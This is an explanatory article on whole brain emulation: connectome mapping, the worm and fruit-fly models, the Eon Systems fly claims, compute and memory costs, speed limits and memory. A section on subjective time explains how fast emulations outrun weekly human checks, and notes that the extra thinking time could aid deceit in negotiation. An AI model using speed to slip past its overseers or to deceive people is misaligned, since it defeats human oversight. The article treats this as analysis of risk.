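# Risks of whole brain emulation: speed, memory and the transfer of values

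## What a brain emulation is and how near one is

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that copies the brain of one particular person, called the original, closely enough to think and act as that person would. Popular writing usually calls the idea mind uploading. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for emulation in 2008, and since then neuroscientists have mapped the complete brains of a few very small animals and built rough working models of them. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and by the stricter definitions nobody has emulated an animal brain either.

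### Scan, model, run

The work has three steps: scan the brain, turn the scan into a model, and run the model with a body and surroundings.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people then correct the places where it has merged two cells or split one. The product is a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them. The images show the shape of cells well but show little of their chemistry. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), they mostly miss the transmitter a neuron releases, the receptors on the receiving cell and the ion channels in the membrane.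 These govern how strongly one cell acts on another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until a light microscope can resolve it, and keeps more of the chemistry.

In the second step, a modeller has to fill those gaps by writing equations for each neuron and each connection, then finding numbers to put in them. A map showing that two cells touch gives little information about when either one fires, so some of the numbers come from recordings of living animals. In the third step, the modeller attaches a simulated or robotic body, so that the senses provide input to the model, the model moves the body, and the movement changes what the senses detect. The modeller can then find earlier mistakes by comparing the result with the real animal.

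A program can sound like a person without emulating that person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model that learns a writer's style and opinions from their diary. They class it as a simulation, because it matches outputs without reproducing what caused them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing their causes at some chosen level of biological detail. If both were asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the language model would most likely make something up, while the emulation would either remember the event or report that it remembers nothing. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so it barely constrains what the model does in circumstances the writer never described.

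### Signals and update rules

Neurons pass signals to one another within thousandths of a second. Over minutes to weeks, the neurons and their connections also change with experience. Some connections strengthen, others weaken, new ones grow and old ones disappear. The rules that govern this slower change are called the brain's update rules. The division between fast signals and slower changes is partly a convenience. In worms, for example, small signalling proteins called neuropeptides act over seconds to hours.

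An emulation that had the signalling but lacked the update rules would be a frozen emulation. It might recognise its original's sister, speak its original's languages and lose its temper at the usual things, as far as these depend on connections the scan had captured. But it could not learn. It would remember a conversation only until the resulting activity died down, and it could not get better at a task or get used to its new situation.

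Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on how far their connections can change, from completely static networks to ones that grow and prune connections. Maximilian Schons, one of the co-authors, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must include wiring that changes with activity. A single scan records the connections at one moment, so it cannot show how they change. Researchers have to work out the rules for that change from living tissue, and an emulation with the wrong rules might come to differ from its original in character as well as in memory.

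Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a study led by Columbia University that combined a connectome with other data to explain how one circuit in the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish learns. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, though it covers only part of the hindbrain.

### The worm and the fly

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986 after about fifteen years of work, much of it tracing by hand with coloured pens. They counted roughly 5,000 chemical synapses (the junctions where one neuron releases neurotransmitter onto another) and 600 direct electrical contacts. That first map was a composite of several animals. Biologists now have about ten maps of the worm's brain from separate individuals,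 more than for any other species.

Forty years on, the models still do much less than the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but following chemical trails and learning, as real worms do, remain goals. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm adds basic sensing and a realistic zigzag path. Part of the reason for the gap is that signals between neurons often don't follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues found this in an experiment recounted by Zanichelli and colleagues. They used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who works on digital models of small nervous systems, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring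 diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons, and its models have done surprisingly well. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the whole brain of one adult female: 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software drew the first version, and research groups, paid teams and volunteers corrected it. Where the map overlapped with an earlier map of half of another fly's brain, the strong connections and the counts of each cell type largely agreed. However, the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and remembering smells, varied a good deal between the two animals. This matters for emulation because a copy of one particular fly would have to reproduce such differences, which a model of flies in general can ignore. The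 same is presumably true of people.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an only slightly smaller version of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a running model. Each model neuron adds up its input, leaks some of it away, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. In outline, when neuron *i* fires, the voltage of neuron *j* changes by

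Δ*V* = *s* × *n* × *W*

where *n* is the number of synapses from *i* to *j*, *s* is +1 or −1 depending on whether *i* excites or inhibits, and *W* is the effect of a single synapse. Only part of this came from measurement.

| Ingredient | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | The electron microscope images |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | A machine-learning prediction from the same images |
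| Threshold, leak and other membrane values | Earlier fly studies, with one set of values for every neuron |
| Effect of a single synapse (*W*) | One free number for the entire brain |
| Activity at rest | Zero, by assumption |
| Neuromodulators (chemicals that retune whole circuits) | Left out |

The model did strikingly well given how much of it was assigned. Shiu and colleagues used it to predict which of 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region would make the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and then activated the same neurons with light in living flies. The model picked out 11 types, and 10 of them produced the movement. So did 4 of the 95 it ruled out. That makes 101 correct out of 106, which somewhat overstates the model's success, because only 14 types produced the movement and predicting "no" for every type would have scored 92. A control experiment is better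 evidence that the wiring itself carries the information. With the true connections, sugar-sensing neurons drove the feeding muscle's motor neuron in every run. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in 1 run out of 100.

The failures come from what the modellers assigned or left out. One cell type seems to work by silencing a neuron that silences others, which the model cannot reproduce because its neurons all rest at zero and so have no activity to silence. Another appears to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The successes of this frozen model are also limited to a few reflexes: the tests concerned feeding and grooming of the antennae, and even a strong sugar signal activated only 455 neurons.

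### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Philip Shiu now heads engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats, with a map of its brain shown alongside. Within days the chief executive, Michael Andregg, said the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* distinguished the project from earlier ones that used machine learning in place of brain data.

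Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a loop that joins Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. The body moves for another 15 milliseconds and sends back new sensory input. The engineers set by hand how strongly each command neuron they used affects speed or turning. The leg movements come from controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The company acknowledges that the visual activity in the video hardly affects behaviour, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

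*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that very little of the behaviour has to come from the brain model, because a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Eon's system contains none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn a command to walk into coordinated steps in a living fly.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm brain to the fly body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got the fly to walk. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk came from the training rather than the worm's wiring. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus suspects that a random network would do as well in Eon's system, and Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full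 blown copy".

The sphinx undermines lifelike movement as evidence, but it doesn't undermine the 2024 brain model, which passed tests on living flies that involved no simulated body. Carboncopies, a non-profit organisation that promotes emulation research, asks for checks on whether the activity inside the model matches known biological patterns. An easier first check would be to run Eon's loop with shuffled connections, as Shiu and colleagues once did with the brain alone. By mid-October 2026 Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system, according to *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"), an overview in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант. The same article traces the accuracy figures of 91 and 95 per cent that circulated with the video, neither of which measures how faithfully anyone has copied a fly. The first comes from the 2024 paper and describes predictions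 about feeding and grooming, while the second appeared in Eon's announcements.

Other groups openly use the connectome as a starting point for training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave an artificial network the fly's exact wiring and trained it to control a simulated fly body. The resulting controller is not a copy of any fly, though it may turn out to be good engineering.

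The maps keep improving. In September 2026 Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and their collaborators published the connectome of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, which Eon had to replace with trained controllers.

### Costs and dates for a mouse and a human

The mouse is the usual next target, with about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and would take up to 17 years. When Schons read that, he found the idea of brain emulation absurd. He now thinks the connectome would take about five years and $100 million, and credits protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, expansion microscopy, and a Google program that does much of the proofreading.

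His figure assumes a steep fall in costs that has yet to happen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm map and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million would mean spending less than $1.50 a neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost over $120 billion; at the zebrafish price, it would cost $8.6 trillion. These totals simply multiply the price per neuron and are probably too low, since human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The raw images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least two thousand times as much as for a mouse. The McGovern Institute reports a slower estimate of another 10 to 15 years for the mouse map.

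Schons gives no year for a human brain emulation, but he expects one to be running "likely in the next few decades", given enormous investment. He thinks the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that much of the fly research community had thought a fly upload was probably decades away. Both forecasts are informed guesses, and they disagree about flies, the easiest case.

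The main obstacle may be recording brain activity rather than paying for mapping. Nobody has recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the most neurons recorded at once in a mouse is about a million, or roughly 1 per cent of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future, whereas dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. They therefore plan to learn in worms, flies and fish how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, then apply what they learn to larger brains where nobody can check every cell. If that inference works, human emulation becomes a very large engineering project, but otherwise even a perfect human connectome would not be enough to run an emulation.

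Work on the human brain is still far from either outcome. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, at a small fraction of natural speed, but they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

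The phrase "digital twin" can also mislead. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* covers a study that modeled the brains of 6,986 people. Each model has 90 regions, with parameters adjusted to fit that person's scans. These models may help dementia research, but they don't contain anyone's memories. In November 2026, Stanford announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain, trained on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility.

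Several neuroscientists are sceptical of human brain emulation. Alan Jasanoff of MIT finds it hard to imagine, given present knowledge, how anyone could move a mind into a machine, though he adds "never say never". Jeffrey Brown, who builds brain-mapping software in an MIT laboratory, points out that nobody has a list of all the circuits in the human brain and that the field has no agreed standard for a good enough copy. Januszewski and Jain, whose maps are among the best evidence for optimism, say that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". Ila Fiete, also at MIT, thinks it could be possible, but sees the difficulty in going from well-understood circuits to the many whose function nobody knows. On this evidence, a human emulation within ten years looks very unlikely, and forecasts beyond that rest mostly on judgement.

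The worry about emulation does not depend on when one might be built. A successful emulation would copy a person's character as well as their skills, including any vanity, vengefulness or recklessness. The original can do only so much harm, partly because they are one person who thinks at human speed, gets tired and forgets. A copy that ran much faster and remembered more might do far more harm, even with the same character and no worse intentions. No present theory is complete enough to let anyone measure consciousness with confidence, Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theoretical neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute. But the risk does not depend on whether the copy is conscious or is "the same person" as the original, because a program that plans, persuades and bears grudges as the original would will affect other people either way.

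## How fast an emulation could think

A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire and its signals travel at tens of metres a second, while a transistor switches in less than a billionth of a second. An emulation would outpace its original by less than this factor of about a million, because a computer needs many operations to work out what one neuron does in a millisecond, and its chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

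The speed-up factor is the subjective time an emulation lives through divided by the calendar time that passes meanwhile:

*T* = *k* × *t*

An emulation's subjective time *T* is calendar time *t* multiplied by its speed-up factor *k*. With a factor of 5, an emulation does five days of thinking in one calendar day.

Older writing often assumes much larger speedups. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work and typically run about a thousand times faster than a person. The economy might double every month, so the whole era could end within a year or two, which would be one or two thousand subjective years for a typical emulation. Hanson expects speeds to vary with the job, since only some work would justify the price of the fastest hardware. Feygin and co-authors, in a paper on whom to upload first, assume an emulation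 could do in a fraction of a second thinking that would take a person far longer. To fit a day of thought into one second, an emulation would have to run 86,400 times faster than a person.

The chips of 2026 show how far hardware would have to improve, but they don't prove Hanson wrong, because he was writing about the hardware of the next century or so.

### Steps, chips and waiting

A simulation advances in steps, each typically covering 100 microseconds of brain time. At each step, the computer works out the new state of every neuron and passes on any signals before starting the next. An emulation running at natural speed has 100 microseconds to complete each step, and one running *k* times as fast has 100/*k* microseconds. In that time, the chips must fetch data from memory, do the arithmetic and exchange data with one another.

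Adding chips shortens the arithmetic, but only the part that can be split. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* chips finish the job

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one chip. This is Amdahl's law. With *s* at 1 per cent, no number of chips gets past a hundredfold gain.

The work of emulating a brain divides well among chips at first, because each chip can simulate its own small block of tissue. But smaller blocks require more communication per neuron. Dividing a cube of tissue into eight smaller cubes gives each one an eighth of the neurons but a quarter of the original surface area, so the traffic per neuron across the surface doubles. Long nerve fibres that link distant regions add to the traffic.

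### How much detail

The amount of arithmetic an emulation needs depends on how much biology the model includes, and nobody knows how much it has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), estimates the computing power needed at many levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that its estimates for a human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. According to AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought three levels were most plausible. The projected years below come from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

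| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOPS | Earliest year, supercomputer | Earliest year, $1 million of commodity computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

Supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ FLOPS in the early 2020s, a little later than the roadmap projected. The dates matter less than the difference in computing requirements between the rows. If a faithful copy needs the second level rather than the first, it requires ten thousand times as much computation.

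A much lower figure, 10¹⁵, often appears beside these, but it estimates the computing needed to match the brain's performance at tasks, which a machine could do without resembling anyone's brain. It is the central figure in Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, for which he consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation.

### From operations to dollars

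The more detailed of the two reference models that Zanichelli and colleagues use falls between the first two rows of the table. It divides each neuron into five connected compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses tire with use and recover. A step takes about 345 operations for each neuron and 8 for each synapse. With 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 steps a second, the total is

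10,000 × (86 billion × 345 + 170 trillion × 8) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The synapses account for 98 per cent of it.

The hardware this requires can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers. The H100's headline speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, but it reaches this speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. On the scattered arithmetic of a brain simulation it runs at about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOPS, so the model needs about 209,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues judge a human emulation to be within the capabilities of Colossus, a cluster where xAI first installed 100,000 H100s, but they use the headline speed. At the slower speed, the emulation would need about two clusters of that initial size.

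Memory bandwidth makes the problem much worse. If the program reads 16 bytes for every synapse at every step, it has to move 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so the program would need nine million of them. Reusing data a chip has already fetched might reduce this to several hundred thousand.

Most of the work in a step-by-step simulation is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so almost every step changes nothing of interest at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one go how far the synapse has recovered since the last signal. This takes about 100 operations per signal, while the step-by-step method takes 80,000 operations a second for each synapse. At one signal a second, the event-driven method reduces the work on synapses 800-fold.

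The total computation falls only about 44-fold, because the voltages inside the neurons change continuously and still need updating at every step. Handling events scattered across memory uses up some of that saving. Tests on single chips suggest a threefold loss on the synapse part, and no published test covers tens of thousands of chips. A reasonable estimate of the overall saving is 10 to 50 times, and the lower half of that range is safer to assume.

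Storing most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the speed of the arithmetic and saves about a third of the memory. But the reference model describes a frozen emulation, without update rules, and adding them roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the data for each synapse.

The arithmetic then needs only about 5,000 chips. But the data for every synapse must stay in fast memory, whether or not the program is using it, and that comes to about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the data takes about 44,000 chips. Memory therefore determines how many chips an emulation needs and, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, how much it costs.

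| Weak synapses deleted | Data to hold | H100-equivalents, rounded | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Exact division gives about 44,000, 25,000 and 12,500 chips, so the rounded figures are low. The two lower rows also depend on deleting the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be harmless in a detailed brain model. Deleting them is especially risky in a copy of one person, because some of what distinguishes that person may lie in weak connections. If the data for learning needs full 32-bit precision, the first row rises to about 56,000 chips. The range of 10,000 to 40,000 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for this model on these chips.

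At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation for a year would cost about $350 million. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. Per hour of thought, an emulation would cost 200 times as much at natural speed and still 40 times as much at five times natural speed.

### Why about five times, and why perhaps less

The same figures limit speed. Spread over 20,000 chips, 86 billion neurons come to 4.3 million per chip. Updating them takes a chip about 11 microseconds per step, even with 16-bit numbers. At five times natural speed, a step can last at most 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for signals and communication. At ten times, it can last at most 10 microseconds, and updating the neurons alone takes longer than that. At a hundred times, a step must fit into one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and come back.

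A speed-up factor of five is an upper limit, and memory bandwidth may lower it. Each signal that reaches a synapse makes the chip read and write about 64 bytes. With moderate pruning and one signal a second per synapse, an emulation at natural speed moves about 6 petabytes a second. In theory the 20,000 chips can move 60 petabytes a second, but they reach only 10 to 30 per cent of that when the data is scattered, which leaves 6 to 18. That allows a speed-up factor of about one to three. If neurons fire three times a second on average, the emulation may run slower than the original brain.

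More biological detail would slow the emulation further. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With just one hundred compartments instead of five, updating the neurons would take about 230 microseconds per step, and the emulation would run at less than half natural speed. At the roadmap's second level, 10²² FLOPS, an emulation at natural speed would need nearly 80 million H100s, not counting any reduction from event-driven methods. The AI 2027 forecast put the world's total at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

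A rich owner could buy more speed. Ten times as many chips would supply ten times the memory traffic, raising the speedup from 1–3 times to roughly 10–30 times, at $400,000 an hour. Beyond that, network delay limits the speed. With 200,000 chips, updating the neurons takes just over one microsecond and a round-trip message takes about another, so the speedup stays below 50 times however fast the memory is.

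These are calculations. The nearest real test, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University, used 14,000 graphics chips and simpler neurons, and ran at about 1/120 of natural speed. An emulation running at five times natural speed would be 600 times faster than that, with a more complicated model on a broadly similar number of chips. Better programming could close part of that gap, since neuroscientists have only recently begun to use large clusters of such chips. Even natural speed would be a considerable achievement for a first emulation on the hardware of 2026.

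### What better hardware would change

Human emulations are unlikely to run on the hardware of 2026, because scanning and modelling will take longer to develop. Chips will have improved by then, but unevenly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. If these trends continue for ten years, arithmetic will be some 240 times faster, memory bandwidth about 10 times higher and link bandwidth about 5 times higher. Memory limits that now allow a speed-up factor of one to three would then allow 10 to 30, if the links between chips were fast enough. Reaching a factor of 1,000 would take 25 to 30 years on the memory trend alone.

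Larger memories help with cost more than with speed. If each chip held four times as much data, the emulation would need 5,000 chips instead of 20,000. But each chip would have four times as many neurons to update, so unless it also did arithmetic faster, the emulation's maximum speed would fall to about twice that of a biological brain.

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. On paper, it could hold one emulation that can learn. A supercomputer in its class typically costs about $600 million. Hardware is a smaller obstacle than the lack of a usable scan and correct update rules. If those problems take decades to solve while chips keep improving, there could be a hardware overhang, meaning that when emulation first works, there would already be enough computing power to run many copies or very fast ones.

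Purpose-built hardware might do much better. Neuromorphic chips build electronic neurons into the circuit and store each neuron's data nearby, so the data has less distance to travel. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest such systems, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 of these systems for the neurons, but over 1,300 for the synapses. Neuromorphic chips also work best with simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that more realistic neurons, whose voltages change continuously, are hard to adapt to event-driven hardware.

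Hanson's thousandfold speed-up would leave a tenth of a microsecond for each step. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so a hall full of AI chips is too big for all its parts to exchange data at every step. But biological signals are slow too. A signal takes several milliseconds, or dozens of steps, to cross ten centimetres of brain, so chips that hold distant regions could exchange data less often, as long as chips that hold neighbouring tissue were close together. Physics doesn't rule out a thousandfold speed-up, but the machine would have to be compact and laid out rather like a brain.

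Engineers might also be able to reduce the computation needed by training a smaller artificial network to reproduce an emulation's activity, a method called distillation. If that network needed only Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOPS, it would run on a handful of chips, and both the cost and the limits on speed would be quite different. Copying the next few seconds of someone's behaviour seems feasible. It is much less clear that the network would change over months as the person would, and checking this would require long runs of the full emulation. At five times natural speed, one subjective year takes 73 days and costs about $70 million. A network that matched only outward behaviour would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, rather than an emulation.

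### Subjective time and the weekly check

Even a modest speed-up reduces how closely people can supervise an emulation. If human overseers inspect it once a week, an emulation running at natural speed has seven days between inspections. At five times natural speed it has 35 days of its own time, long enough to finish a project or abandon one plan for another, and at a thousand times it has about 19 years.

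| Speed-up factor | Subjective time between weekly checks | Calendar time for one subjective week | A one-minute wait, in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/120 (the 2024 simulation) | 84 minutes | 2.3 years | Half a second |
| 1 | 7 days | 7 days | 1 minute |
| 5 | 35 days | 34 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 19 years | 10 minutes | Nearly 17 hours |

Checking more often solves only part of the problem, because somebody has to read what the emulation has done. An emulation running nonstop at five times human speed lives through 840 subjective hours in a calendar week. Following all of it at natural speed would take 21 reviewers, each working 40 hours a week. At 1,000 times human speed, it would take 4,200 reviewers to follow one emulation. Reviewers could instead sample its work or use software to search the records, but either way they might miss something.

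Overseers can also pause an emulation until they have caught up, which nobody can do with a person, but pausing reduces the advantage of speed. An emulation that must wait for human approval after each subjective day progresses only as fast as people approve its work.

### What speed leaves alone

People spend much of their time waiting for things other than their own thoughts. Nerve cells grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature, however quickly the biologist thinks. Faster thinking would not speed up a robot arm, a delivery lorry or a court hearing either. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain, a one-month wait would last 83 subjective years.

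Amdahl's law applies here too. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and the rest is waiting, a speed-up factor of *k* reduces the project's length to

*p*/*k* + (1 − *p*)

of what it was. Take a project that is half thinking. A factor of 5 cuts it to 60 per cent of its former length, and a factor of 1,000 cuts it to just over 50. The enormous extra speed saves only another tenth. When thinking makes up 90 per cent, the figures are 28 per cent and 10 per cent, so high speed is worth most in subjects like mathematics, where a person can get a long way alone. Even there an emulation may depend on ordinary computers. A program that runs for an hour would keep it waiting for 42 subjective days at a factor of 1,000.

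Other people would also limit how fast an emulation could act. To win over a committee, it would have to wait for the members to read, discuss and think over its proposal. But it could use the waiting time to think. If the other person in a conversation speaks for thirty seconds, an emulation running at five times human speed has two and a half subjective minutes to prepare an answer. At 1,000 times, it has more than eight hours. That would give it an advantage in negotiation or deceit without any increase in intelligence.

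Running an emulation faster gives the same mind more time to think. More time helps when someone already has a method that works and only needs to carry it out, or when they can try many possibilities and recognise a good one. It helps much less when they lack the necessary idea or information, or can't keep enough of the problem in mind at once. Someone who has failed to understand a proof after years of trying may still not understand it after a thousand more. An emulation of someone who trusts their first impressions too much will probably do the same, and will act on more of them before anybody objects.

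Extra time is also more useful to a mind that can learn. An emulation with working update rules could spend its 19 years studying medicine or law and become more capable than its original, while a frozen emulation running at the same speed would become no more capable in that time.

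## Whether an emulation would have perfect memory

How much an emulation gained from extra thinking time would depend partly on how much of it the emulation remembered. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, write that an emulation would be "born" with "perfect, infallible memory", but they offer no argument for this. The claim also conflicts with their starting assumption that the emulation is indistinguishable from the original brain and inherits its traits. The original brain forgets names and has some false memories, so an emulation with infallible memory would not be an exact copy.

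An emulation could forget even though the computer running it would store the strength of every simulated connection exactly. Forgetting is partly a change in those strengths, and when the update rules weaken a connection, the computer stores the new value as exactly as it stored the old one. The idea that an emulation would have perfect memory presumably comes from the way computers store files.

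"Perfect memory" might also mean something added to the copied brain. The emulation could keep searchable records of what it saw and heard. Its operators could save snapshots of its complete state, from which they could restart or copy it. Or engineers could edit the brain so that it no longer forgot.

### The copied brain's own memory

An emulation would start with whatever its original could remember at death, provided the scan captured the connections that hold those memories. It might also retain some memories that the original could no longer recall. *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017) describes an experiment in which animals learned to fear the stimulation of a nerve pathway with light after researchers paired it with a shock. Weakening the pathway removed the fear, and strengthening it again brought the fear back. In a human brain, nobody knows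 which connections to strengthen to recover the memory of a particular forgotten event. Deleting weak synapses might permanently destroy such faint traces.

Once running, the emulation would forget at the human rate in subjective time. At 1,000 times natural speed, an instruction its overseers gave a month ago would be 83 subjective years old, and the emulation might have forgotten it.

A faithful emulation would also misremember events as people do, and be just as sure of its mistakes. People rebuild an event from fragments when they recall it, and they can mix in things they imagined or heard later. In *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news*, 845 participants, nearly 23 per cent of the sample, reported remembering at least one news story that the researchers had made up.

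Even to have an ordinary memory, an emulation would need correct rules for weakening connections between neurons as well as strengthening them. If the simulated connections weakened too slowly, the emulation would accidentally remember more than its original would have, and if they weakened too quickly, it would remember less.

### Frozen emulations and amnesia

A frozen emulation would soon forget any new conversation, but its old memories would not fade, because nothing would weaken the connections that store them. After a subjective century, it would remember the wedding of the person it was copied from as well as it did on the first day.

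Some people with brain damage live in a similar condition. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new memories of events after a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat epilepsy. Over three days he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. Another patient, whom researchers call Angie, has had profound amnesia since a head injury in 1985. She has nonetheless acquired remarkable practical abilities, she understands which parts of her memory still work, and her sense of who she is has continued to mature.

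These patients can still learn in some ways because the damage spared other parts of the brain. A frozen emulation could not learn in any of these ways. It could read notes, as people with amnesia often do, but it would never get quicker at using them. It would also keep every grudge the original person held at death, but a new insult would upset it for a few minutes at most.

### Searchable records

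A log of everything the emulation saw and heard would come closest to a perfect memory, because no process in the brain could alter it. Compressed video takes roughly a gigabyte an hour, so a subjective year would fill about 9 terabytes, or about one four-hundredth of the 3.5 petabytes needed to store the emulation's synapses. With a good search program, the emulation could find the exact words someone used in a meeting eleven subjective years earlier.

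The log would begin on the day the emulation first ran, so it would hold nothing from the original's life except documents that already existed. It would also omit thoughts and feelings unless the emulation wrote them down. Operators could also save neural activity, but nobody can work out from such a recording what the person was thinking. And the log would help only if the emulation consulted it, and people seldom check a memory that feels certain.

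### Snapshots

A snapshot preserves everything the emulation remembered at one moment, true or false. The running emulation couldn't search it like a log, because nobody knows how to read a particular memory from a pattern of synapses. The operators would have to start the snapshot as a second emulation and ask it. A copy saved on the evening after a negotiation would describe it as a person would that evening, including anything they had misunderstood. At the rental prices estimated earlier, an hour's conversation with the copy at natural speed would cost $20,000 to $80,000.

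Storing the snapshots adds to the expense. If each takes up 3.5 petabytes, saving one every subjective day requires about 1.3 exabytes (1.3 billion gigabytes) per subjective year, though saving only the connections that had changed would reduce this. Each snapshot must also record what the neurons were doing at that moment, or the restarted copy would lose its train of thought.

Restarting an emulation from an old snapshot would also erase the memories it had formed since. If operators reset an emulation to Monday's state, it would remember nothing from Tuesday, including any promise it made or secret it learned. Whoever controlled the snapshots could therefore make it forget far more thoroughly than a person can forget.

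### Editing out forgetting

To stop an emulated brain from forgetting, engineers would have to change its update rules. *The Biology of Forgetting* (2017) describes three ways that brains forget: new neurons grow, memories interfere with one another, and certain signals slowly break memories down. Biologists understand the signals best. "Forgetting cells" release dopamine onto the neurons that hold a memory, activating a protein called Rac1, which leads to changes in those neurons' internal skeleton.

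Researchers have slowed forgetting in animals by blocking single steps in the process. Richards and Frankland report that mice normally recognised a familiar object one day after training but not after three days. Mice with reduced Rac1 activity still recognised it after five. In rats, the memory of a mild shock normally disappeared within a day, but a peptide that kept certain receptors at the synapses preserved it for at least a day. Each experiment tested one simple task over a few days, so neither shows whether an animal that forgot nothing for years could still learn.
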